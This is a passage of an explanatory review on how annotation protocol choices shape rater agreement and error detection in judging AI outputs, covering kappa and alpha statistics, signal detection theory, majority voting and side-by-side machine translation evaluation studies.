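# How annotation protocol design affects rater agreement and error detection

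## What a rating protocol fixes, and how agreement and detection are measured

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' outputs. The annotation protocol is everything the task's organiser fixes, including the instructions, screen layout, time, pay, workload, feedback and tools. Two measures describe how well the rating goes. Agreement is how often raters give the same item the same rating, and the detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters flag. A flaw is any defect that a correct rating would reflect, such as a false claim, a bug or a mistranslation. Agreement can be high even when the detection rate is low, because raters who agree may all have overlooked the same flaw.

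### What the ratings are for

One use of ratings is to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then fine-tunes the language model to score highly with the reward model. This process does not penalize a response for a flaw that every rater overlooks. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset for comparing pairwise preferences with rubric scoring, describes them as the two dominant kinds of human feedback in fields where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what to check and how to score it.

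Researchers also use ratings to compare finished systems. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how computational linguists evaluate long AI-written texts. It reports that the field still treats human ratings as the gold standard because automated metrics work poorly on such texts.

A newer use is to check AI raters, which do the same job as human ones. Mei and colleagues found that, at one large conference, the share of papers applying people and AI raters to the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In a typical check, from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether 90 chatbot responses committed particular violations, with two people judging each response. The AI rater gave the same label as the human in 86.7% of the comparisons. This kind of check treats the human ratings as correct, so if the people miss a flaw and the AI rater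 catches it, the catch counts as the AI's error.

### The choices in one task

Suppose a company has 100 answers that its chatbot gave to medical questions and wants to know which contain a false claim. The company first has to choose the unit that raters will judge, either the whole answer or each sentence. It then chooses the layout. In single-response rating, the rater sees and judges one answer at a time; in side-by-side rating, the screen shows two or more answers to the same question. The company also has to choose how raters record their verdicts. In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, the most common forms were a yes-or-no judgment (26% of papers), a choice between two outputs (22%), a Likert scale with a few graded options (22%), and a numeric score (21%).

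The instruction "Mark any false claim" leaves each rater to decide whether an outdated dosage counts, but a rubric can settle that in advance. Under a flat fee per answer, a rater who looks up every claim earns less per hour than one who skims. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) warns that such schemes reward speed over accuracy. The protocol also sets the workload, which includes how many answers one person rates in a sitting and how many people rate each answer.

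The organiser may also mix in gold items, for which the correct label is already known, to score the raters or give them feedback. Raters may work with no tools, a search engine, or an AI system that proposes a verdict. Using an AI system creates a risk of over-reliance, where a rater follows a wrong suggestion on an answer they would have judged better alone. The protocol also determines which answers raters see. If they receive only answers that a filter flagged as suspicious, the prevalence of flaws (the share of items that are flawed) will probably be much higher than in ordinary traffic.

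Published studies often leave these choices out. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 such details in each paper and counted even a brief mention, but more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer. About half included the guidelines for raters, 29% gave information on pay, 22% described some procedure for ensuring quality and 46% reported an agreement figure. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether a difference in agreement between two studies came from the raters, the texts or the protocol.

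### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same label, divided by the number of items. With more than two raters, one takes the share of agreeing pairs on each item and averages over the items. Some of this agreement would arise even if the raters guessed, so researchers usually correct for chance:

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it.

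The kappas differ in what they take chance to be. For Cohen's kappa, one assumes that a guessing rater would still use each label as often as he or she actually did. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the two raters gave label $k$, then

$$P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Randolph's kappa sets $P_e = 1/K$, on the assumption that a guessing rater would use all $K$ labels equally often. With two raters, it equals an older coefficient, S.

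Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a table in which two people sort 100 utterances into two categories. With the categories renamed "flawed" and "sound", it could come from two raters checking the company's 100 answers:

| | A: flawed | A: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: flawed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: sound | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

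The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 answers, so raw agreement is 0.70. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 on "flawed" plus 0.7 × 0.6 on "sound", or 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348. For Randolph's kappa, chance agreement is 1/2, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is 0.30 in the table. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 differ. With 70 "flawed" and 130 "sound" labels, $D_e$ = 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) = 0.457, so alpha is 0.344. When two raters label everything, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James treats them as equivalent. Alpha pools the raters' labels, while kappa uses each rater's label frequencies separately. Alpha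 is popular because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

The choice of statistic matters most when flaws are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of the 100 answers, but never the same one. They still agree on the 90 answers that both pass. Randolph's kappa is 0.80, which looks excellent. Cohen's kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, because it puts chance agreement at 0.905 (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05). Another weakness of Randolph's kappa is that adding unused labels raises it, as Artstein and Poesio note for S. A third, unused label in the table above would raise Randolph's kappa from 0.40 to 0.55.

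Researchers often describe these numbers as "moderate" or "substantial", but James points out that the thresholds are not universally accepted. Whether a figure is good depends on the task. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), an AI rater reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote of human raters, while the human experts reached only 0.724 among themselves.

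### Detection, misses and false alarms

To measure how well raters detect flaws, a researcher needs an answer key, which is a set of labels treated as correct. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that a rater flags, and the flawed items the rater doesn't flag are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the rater flags. Both rates are necessary because a rater who flags everything detects every flaw but also flags every sound item.

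Different answer keys can give different detection rates for the same table of 100 answers, with no change in kappa or alpha. If the only flawed answers are the 20 that both raters flagged, both raters have a detection rate of 100%, with false alarm rates of 12.5% for A (10 of 80 sound answers) and 25% for B (20 of 80). If 30 of the 50 answers that neither rater flagged are also flawed, each rater caught 20 of the 50 flawed answers, and both detection rates drop to 40%.

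A false positive rate is only as reliable as the reference labels used to calculate it. In the study of UX recommendations, the AI rater initially had a false positive rate of 0.43. After the researchers added one sentence telling it to judge more conservatively, its kappa with the human majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Because human votes were the reference, this improvement means that the AI rater's labels moved closer to people's, but not necessarily that they became more accurate.

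### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with two thermometers. A mercury thermometer that is consistent to within 0.1°C is more reliable than an infrared one that is consistent to within 0.4°C. If the maker had printed the mercury thermometer's scale two degrees too high, its readings would be just as consistent but all wrong, and taking more of them would not reveal the error.

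Agreement between raters is evidence that their ratings are reliable. When a question has one right answer, ratings need some reliability to be valid, because if two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But reliable ratings can still be invalid. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both mistaken.

An experiment on chatbot replies shows how a protocol can manufacture agreement. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) split twelve researchers into six pairs and gave every pair the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two pairs followed the full procedure. Partners rated the same 50 replies separately on a five-point scale, discussed their differences for half an hour, and rated the replies again in shuffled order until their average Cohen's kappa reached 0.7. They then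 repeated the process with a new batch. Both pairs reached the threshold, but they wrote different rules to do so. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, and the other by its length and factual correctness. Agreement was higher within each pair than between the two pairs.

Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowd workers chosen for agreeing with the researchers on a trial batch. On information content, workers using the first pair's guidelines agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.09, those using the second pair's at 0.20, and workers across the two sets at 0.13. The experiment is small, and the researchers who rated were co-authors, but it is enough to show that a kappa of 0.7 can reflect an understanding between two people that others do not get from their written guidelines.

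Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will rate consistently but measure something other than what the organiser intended. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it does not show which set of verdicts was better.

Hiring more raters does not solve the problem. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, imagine a panel whose labels are correct on 90% of items. A classifier that is always right would score 90% against this panel. So would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated all of the panel's errors and made an equal number of errors on other items. They also prove that no finite panel size guarantees the score that the true labels would give. The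 remedy is information from outside the panel, such as a biopsy that confirms a tumour, an outcome that settles a forecast or an investigation that establishes fraud. Where no such information exists, a researcher can plant a known error, for example by changing a correct figure in an answer, and count how many raters notice it.

All this assumes that there is a correct answer. Whether a joke is funny has no correct answer, as Resnick and colleagues observe, and disagreement about it may simply reflect taste. Detection rates make sense for false claims and bugs but not for pure preferences, and many real rating tasks ask for both factual judgments and preferences.

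### Five kinds of study

Theoretical work is one of five kinds of research on protocols. It derives what must follow from assumptions about raters, as in the proof about panels, and so helps separate safe inferences from unsafe ones. It doesn't measure agreement or error detection.

In a comparison without an answer key, researchers have people rate outputs under two or more protocols and compare agreement, speed or the resulting ranking of systems. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference in agreement to the protocol, but they cannot tell whether the extra agreement comes from raters catching the same errors or missing the same ones. An experiment with an answer key is the most informative design because it can measure agreement, detection and false alarms together. However, the key takes a lot of work to build and is easiest to build for claims that someone can look up. Any mistake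 in the key will also show up as a mistake by the raters.

Planted-flaw tests take less work than labelling every item, because the researcher already knows where the planted flaws are. They measure detection only for the kinds of flaw the researcher thought to insert. False alarms are harder to count, since a rater who flags an untouched item may have found a real flaw that nobody planted.

Rating platforms routinely keep work logs, which record who rated which item, in what order and how long it took. These logs can cover months of ordinary work, which experiments rarely do. They show how pace changes over a session and, where several people rate the same items, how agreement changes. They can be used to measure error detection only if the organiser mixed in gold items or someone checked the outputs afterwards. Organisers don't usually assign workloads at random, so the raters who carry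 on to their thousandth item may differ from those who stopped after ten.

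## Theory: why raters can agree and still miss the same flaws

An agreement statistic counts two raters as agreeing when both pass a flawed answer, just as it does when both catch the flaw. How much this matters depends on how many flaws are of a kind most raters overlook. A small calculation shows that the effect can be large, and that a better protocol can produce lower agreement than a worse one.

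### A worked example

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are flawed. Half of the flaws are obvious, such as a dosage a thousand times too high, and each rater catches 95% of them. The other half are hidden, such as a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Nothing on the screen distinguishes answers with hidden flaws from sound ones, so each rater flags both at the same rate, 0.5%. Each rater therefore detects 47.8% of all flaws, the average of 95% and 0.5%.

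To calculate agreement, we also assume that the two raters err independently within each class of answer. For instance, if A misses an obvious flaw, B is no more likely than usual to miss it. When each rater flags a share $p$ of a class, both flag $p^2$ of it and both pass $(1-p)^2$, so they agree on $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Class of answer | Share of all answers | Share each rater flags | Share on which the two agree |
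|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaw | 2.5% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Hidden flaw | 2.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| Sound | 95% | 0.5% | 99.0% |

Raw agreement, weighted by class size, is 98.8%. Each rater flags 2.86% of all answers, so chance agreement is 0.9444 and Cohen's kappa is (0.9879 − 0.9444) / (1 − 0.9444) = 0.78. Many researchers would call that "substantial", although each rater misses more than half of the flaws. The raters agree more often on the hidden flaws, which they almost never catch, than on the obvious ones.

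Now the company gives its raters a tool that lets each of them independently catch 50% of the hidden flaws. Overall detection rises to 72.5%, but the raters now agree on only half of the hidden flaws, because they don't always catch the same ones. Raw agreement falls to 97.6% and kappa to 0.69. A company that chose its protocol by kappa would therefore reject the tool, even though it improves detection.

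The drop comes from the expression $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$. As raters go from catching almost none of some kind of flaw to catching about half, they disagree more. In this example, kappa stays below its original 0.78 until each rater catches about 80% of the hidden flaws. If they caught 95%, it would be 0.86. So agreement can be high whether raters catch nearly every flaw or miss almost all of the hidden ones.

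### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples of a listener deciding whether white noise contains a tone and a doctor judging a possible tumour on a mammogram. Applied to rating, the theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed answers give more evidence on average, but the distributions for flawed and sound answers overlap. The rater flags an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

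Two numbers then describe the rater. With $H$ for the detection rate (the "hit rate") and $FA$ for the false alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.95) = 1.64$ and $z(0.005) = -2.58$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, and $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A positive $c$ means the rater is reluctant to flag. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide.

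In the worked example, $d'$ is 4.22 for obvious flaws and 0 for hidden ones. When $d'$ is 0, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so urging raters to be more suspicious raises both rates equally. The tool raises $d'$ for hidden flaws to 2.58. A researcher who pooled all the flaws would compute a $d'$ of 2.52 without the tool, which looks respectable even though the raters cannot distinguish half of the flawed answers from sound ones.

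Changing the threshold also affects agreement. Suppose the company leaves out the tool and changes only the instructions. Telling raters to "flag anything doubtful" raises the false alarm rate to 5%, and telling them to "flag only if certain" lowers it to 0.05%. With sensitivity unchanged, the new detection rates follow from the formulas, and agreement can be calculated as before.

| Protocol | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
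|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.8% | 0.5% | 98.8% | 0.78 |
| Original plus tool | 72.5% | 0.5% | 97.6% | 0.69 |
| "Flag anything doubtful" | 52.3% | 5% | 90.7% | 0.32 |
| "Flag only if certain" | 41.2% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.80 |

The strictest instruction gives the highest kappa and the lowest detection rate. The lenient instruction is also a poor choice, because in 1,000 answers each rater catches about two more flaws but raises about 43 more false alarms.

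A fall in the detection rate can therefore mean that raters have become worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones, or only that they have become stricter about what they flag. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about research on vigilance, where people watching for rare events catch fewer of them over time. False alarms can help separate the two explanations, because a loss of sensitivity tends to raise them while a stricter threshold lowers them. But when false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can barely fall. In the table, the strict instruction lowers them from 5 to 0.5 per 1,000 sound answers, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect in a study with 100 sound answers.

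Tools, time and expertise should mainly affect sensitivity, because they change what evidence raters have or how well they can read it. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested this for training. After the session, the analysts' $d'$ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion moved 0.12 towards "AI-generated", a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). The training therefore improved discrimination and did not just make analysts readier to call any image AI-generated, which was a risk because the session showed them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. The criterion may still have shifted somewhat.

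Instructions, pay and feedback should mainly move the threshold, because they change what a miss or a false alarm costs the rater. If correct verdicts cost nothing, a rater who wants to minimise expected cost should flag an answer when

$$P(\text{flaw}) > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

where $C_{FA}$ and $C_{miss}$ are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a scheme fines both errors equally, the rater should flag answers that are more likely flawed than not. If a miss costs nine times as much, a 10% chance of a flaw is enough. Feedback that mentions only false alarms would make raters stricter by the same logic. The share of flawed items matters as well: when flaws are rare, a given amount of evidence is less likely to indicate a real one, and whole crowds can end up passing the same flawed item.

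This division is only approximate. A bonus for accuracy may lead a rater to spend longer on each answer, and an instruction that names a type of flaw may draw attention to evidence the rater would have overlooked. A tool can also make raters more willing to flag flaws. Only a study that reports both detection and false alarms can show whether raters became better at finding flaws or just flagged more often.

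### What a majority vote does

Organisers often collect three ratings per item and take the majority. If each rater independently flags a share $p$ of some class of flaw, the majority flags

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers the cases where all three raters flag the item. The second covers the cases where exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The majority's detection rate minus a single rater's is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. A majority of three raters catches 89.6% of a class of flaw if each rater catches 80%, but only 21.6% if each catches 30%.

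In the original protocol, a vote cuts detection of the hidden flaws from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 13,000. The results still look cleaner, because the vote catches nearly all of the obvious flaws, which raises overall detection from 47.8% to 49.6%, and false alarms almost disappear.

The rule for combining ratings affects how many flaws a panel catches. With the tool, when each rater independently catches half of the hidden flaws, a majority of three also catches half. If the organiser instead counts an answer as flawed when any of the three flags it, the panel catches 87.5% of hidden flaws and 93.7% of all flaws, but the false alarm rate is 1.5% instead of 0.5%. This may be worthwhile if someone checks the flagged answers afterwards.

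Larger panels have the same limitation. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a more realistic version in which some circumstances mislead most voters. An enormous group is then right only in the cases where circumstances favour the truth and in half of those where they favour neither side. Without the tool, an enormous panel in the worked example would judge about 97.5% of all answers correctly but miss every hidden flaw.

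Giving more weight to confident raters may not help either. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired participants only in the analysis and took the more confident member's answer. These answers were more accurate than the better individual's on a perceptual task, but less accurate where most participants were wrong. Koriat argues that confidence tracks how widely others share a judgment, rather than whether it is correct. A protocol that settles disputes in favour of the more confident rater could therefore overrule the one person who noticed a hidden flaw.

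### Correlated misses

The raters in the worked example err independently within each class, but their misses are strongly correlated across all flaws. When A misses a flaw, it is usually a hidden one, so B also misses it 95% of the time. Both raters miss the same 49.6% of flaws, compared with the 27.3% expected if their misses were independent across the whole set.

Raters who work alone can still miss the same flaws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that people who never influence one another can make the same errors because they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. It also describes a dilemma for jury theorems. To make independence plausible, cases must be separated by everything that affects all the voters, but the finer the separation, the more likely it is that some group of cases misleads most of them. For example, separating obvious flaws from hidden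 ones makes independence plausible, but it also shows that nearly every rater misses the hidden ones.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courts and many expert panels violate Condorcet's assumption because everyone judges from the same evidence. Raters who see only the chatbot's answer also share the same evidence. If a false citation looks genuine, it looks genuine to all of them, and a tenth rater adds only another reading of the same misleading text. Giving them the cited paper would add new evidence.

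A shared tool can add evidence and still make raters' errors more alike. Suppose the tool flags half of the hidden flaws and both raters follow it. Detection is 72.5%, the same as when they used the tool independently, but they now catch the same half of the hidden flaws. They therefore agree on every hidden flaw, and kappa is 0.85 instead of 0.69. Adding raters who also follow the tool doesn't help with these flaws. Accepting a flaw when any one rater flags it still catches only 50% of them, compared with 87.5% for three independent raters. A rise in kappa after raters start using a shared tool is therefore weak evidence that the ratings have improved.

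Signal detection theory also applies to how people use such a tool. In cases where a person's own judgment differs from the AI's, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Over-reliance could mean that raters cannot tell good advice from bad, or that they accept advice too readily. Warnings to be sceptical address the second problem, but would also lead raters to reject more good advice.

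Even without a tool, raters under the same pressure may take the same shortcuts. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, and that groups of similar experts may agree well while sharing a bias.

### Skewed labels and kappa

Low kappa is hard to interpret too, because it can result from a lopsided mix of labels. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three AI raters judge whether medical chatbots' answers suggested that the patient get lab tests or see a specialist. Nearly all the labels were "no". Two of the raters, Llama and OLMo, agreed on 97.58% of answers, yet their kappa was 0.000. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.24%, but had a kappa of 0.375.

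Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 94% for OLMo and Qwen and 97.58% for Llama and OLMo, which equals the latter pair's raw agreement. Kappa is zero when one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not, because the first rater's labels then carry no information about the items. Llama may have answered "no" to virtually everything. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models did not agree on which answers deserved a "yes", and the raw percentage hides this.

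The prevalence of flaws can change kappa even when the raters stay the same. Two independent raters who each correctly judge 90% of flawed items and 90% of sound items have a kappa of 0.64 when half of the items are flawed, but 0.25 when 5% are. Their raw agreement is 82% in both cases.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses it in a study where two people checked a system's outputs and judged the vast majority correct. The paper treats kappa, which fell to 0.000 on some subsets, as artificially low, and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) quotes the opposing view of Kraemer and colleagues, that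 reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

Kappa's critics have the weaker case when the task is error detection. If one rater passes every item and another flags 2%, they agree on 98% of items and their AC1 score is high. Their kappa is zero, which reflects that they have shown no shared ability to pick out flawed items. But kappa doesn't show whether the second rater's flags were right, so the practical answer is to report the raw counts for each label and, if possible, to test the raters on a set with more flaws.

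### When agreement is informative

When each item has one correct label, low agreement sets a minimum for the error rate. If two raters disagree on 30% of items, their average error rate is at least 15%, regardless of how their errors are correlated. But more disagreement does not always mean more errors. In the worked example, the tool doubles disagreement from 1.2% to 2.4% of answers, while each rater's error rate falls from 3.1% to 1.9%.

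A protocol that yields very low agreement on factual questions needs fixing. James lists vague instructions and insufficient training among the usual causes of low agreement, along with real subjectivity in the task, which rewriting the guidelines would not remove.

Agreement is a fair proxy for accuracy when raters err independently and are usually right about every kind of item. In the simplest case, half of the items are flawed and each rater is right with probability $a$ on both flawed and unflawed items. Kappa then equals $(2a-1)^2$, so a kappa of 0.64 implies 90% accuracy. Raters who were right only 10% of the time would produce the same kappa, so the calculation requires a reason beyond the agreement data to believe that raters are usually right.

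Resnick and colleagues simulate this kind of situation. Their raters mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones at random, which gives a kappa of 0.25. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% scores only 74% against one rater's labels, but 88% against the majority label of five raters. Under these conditions, a low kappa is a useful sign that the labels are unreliable, and it makes sense to hire more raters.

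Agreement can also help identify good raters. If the other raters are each right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a rater with accuracy $a$ agrees with any one of them on a share $(1-p) + a(2p-1)$ of two-choice items. This share rises with $a$ when $p$ is above one half. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) tested the idea on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasts and general knowledge questions, and found that people whose decisions resembled everyone else's were reliably more accurate.

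That is good evidence for using agreement to screen out careless raters, but the rule can also screen out a rater who catches flaws the others miss. Suppose a third rater, C, joins A and B under the original protocol, looks up every claim and catches 95% of both obvious and hidden flaws. C's kappa is 0.54 with either A or B, while A and B's kappa with each other is 0.78, so a company that dismissed the rater with the lowest agreement would dismiss C, the best of the three.

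Checking the disputed items helps to avoid this mistake. About 61% of disputed answers are flawed when raters use the tool, compared with only about 3% when they are told to flag anything doubtful. Both changes lower kappa, but an expert who checked 50 disputed answers from each protocol could easily tell the improvement from the noise. This check would miss flaws that both raters had passed, so the expert would also need to examine a sample of answers on which the raters agreed.

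## Comparisons without an answer key: side-by-side and single-response rating

Raters might catch more flaws if they see two or more responses at once, because one response could draw attention to what is wrong with another. Several groups of researchers have had people rate the same items both side by side and one at a time. None had an answer key, so even those that counted the errors raters marked could not tell how many of the marks were right.

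### Why comparison might help

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare things. Each item has an average perceived quality, but the impression it makes varies from one look to the next, and a person comparing two items picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the averages are $q_A$ and $q_B$, and both impressions vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the probability of picking A is

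$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If A is better by one standard deviation, people pick it 76% of the time. If it is better by only a fifth of that, they pick it 56% of the time, and two people agree on the winner just 51% of the time. Low agreement on a pair may therefore mean only that the two responses are almost equally good.

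Side-by-side comparison is useful because raters don't need to share a scale. A rater who scores everything a point lower than a colleague will still choose the same response.

Comparison can also change what people pay attention to. Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, asked college students about two second-hand music dictionaries. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) describes one as having 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other as having 10,000 entries and looking new. People who saw only one dictionary valued the new-looking one more, but people who saw both preferred the one with more entries. A torn cover is easy to judge by itself, whereas few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) later reviewed many studies with such reversals between "separate" and "joint" evaluation.

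Omissions, for example, are hard to judge when a rater sees only one output. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025), one Portuguese translation of an eBay help page left out the sentence telling customers they need an account to bid in an auction. The translation read normally without it, and raters needed the English source to notice. A second translation that included the sentence would probably have revealed the omission too.

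But comparison can also make a flaw matter less. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one dinnerware set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. A rater comparing a short, correct answer with a longer one that has more useful facts and one false claim might likewise choose the longer answer. That choice may be reasonable, but it leaves no record of the false claim.

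### How translators mark errors

Most of the direct evidence comes from machine translation, where a leading protocol is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each stretch of text that contains an error, called an error span, and assigns it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) defines a major error as one that significantly alters the meaning of the source, and a minor error as one that is noticeable but doesn't significantly alter the meaning. Most major errors add 5 penalty points and most minor ones add 1, but a minor punctuation error adds 0.1 and gibberish adds 25. The score for each segment, which is one or more sentences, is the sum of these points.

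Error marks give much more information than a single score, but experts differ widely in how many errors they mark. Picinini and Castilho had four professional translators mark errors in the same 41 machine-translated sentences without the source text, and the translators marked 6, 20, 23 and 46 errors. The study used standard instructions that told raters to mark at most five errors per segment, so any beyond five would not be recorded.

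Song and colleagues had professional translators rate news translations, from Chinese to English and from English to German, in three settings. In the first, raters saw one translation at a time and marked errors. In the second, they saw two translations of the same text and marked errors in both. In the third, they saw two translations and said only which was better and whether it was much better. The same three people rated each translation in every setting. To compare the settings, the researchers reduced each person's ratings of a pair to "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

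| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese-English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English-German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese-English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English-German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Both side-by-side settings had higher alphas, but only English-German error marking improved much. All the values are low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. The single-translation ratings were collected in 2023 and the side-by-side ratings in 2024, so an extra year's experience could explain some of the difference. For error marking in the longest third of the Chinese-English segments, alpha was lower with two translations (0.17) than with one (0.20). Those segments averaged 53 words, and many chatbot answers are much longer.

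A general tendency to be harsh or lenient cannot explain the rise in alpha, because each verdict compares two scores from the same person. A better explanation is that raters treat shared errors more consistently when they see both translations together. Suppose translations A and B contain the same mistranslation and no other errors, and a rater has a 50% chance of noticing it on each reading. A rater who scores them separately will mark the error only in A a quarter of the time, only in B a quarter of the time, and in both or neither the other half. Two such raters would reach the same verdict 37.5% of the time. If the translations instead appear together, and a rater who notices the error marks it in both, every verdict is a tie and agreement is perfect, even though each rater still misses the mistranslation half of the time.

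The data fit this explanation. Song and colleagues took the errors that a rater had marked in wording shared by two translations and counted how often the rater had marked the same span in both. Side-by-side error marking raised this rate from 26.8% to 67.5% in Chinese-English and from 45.1% to 78.7% in English-German. The rate also rose for translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 26.8% to 46.9% in Chinese-English and from 45.6% to 63.5% in English-German. Practice with pairs or the extra year may explain this rise.

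Consistency matters for comparing two systems fairly, since a rater who penalises only one of them for a shared error creates a false difference between them. But the measure only includes errors that the rater marked at least once, so it misses any error the rater overlooked in both translations.

### Do pairs expose more errors?

Song and colleagues also claim that the side-by-side settings help raters catch subtle errors that they overlook when they see only one translation. Their evidence is that raters marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-English pairs. In English-German, the mix of error categories hardly changed.

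Some of the increase in Chinese-English came from raters relabelling terminology or style errors as accuracy errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 random segments from one system, they found that raters had left many of these accuracy errors unmarked when they saw only one translation. This is evidence that showing translations in pairs reveals some errors, but that system had the largest increase, so it was the most likely place to find new marks. The researchers do not report how many earlier marks disappeared from those segments, or whether an independent expert considered the new ones correct. The word "subtle" also fits major errors poorly, because the researchers define them as errors that significantly change the meaning.

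In Chinese-English, however, raters marked fewer errors in total when they saw two translations (an average of 2,642 each) than when they saw one (2,936). These averages include one rater whom the researchers excluded from their main results, partly for marking exceptionally many errors. Based on the published standard deviation, that rater must have made about 6,900 marks in the paired setting, so the other seven averaged about 2,030. With one translation, those seven averaged at least 2,550, even if the excluded rater made as many marks as the published figures allow. The raters behind the main results therefore marked at least a fifth fewer errors when they saw translations in pairs.

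In English-German, the average rose slightly, from 900 to 946. One system's translations went through the paired setting twice, which may explain part of the increase. At least in Chinese-English, raters seem to have found some new accuracy errors when they saw translations in pairs, while marking fewer errors of other kinds. It is unknown whether they were right to mark fewer.

### Three translations on one screen

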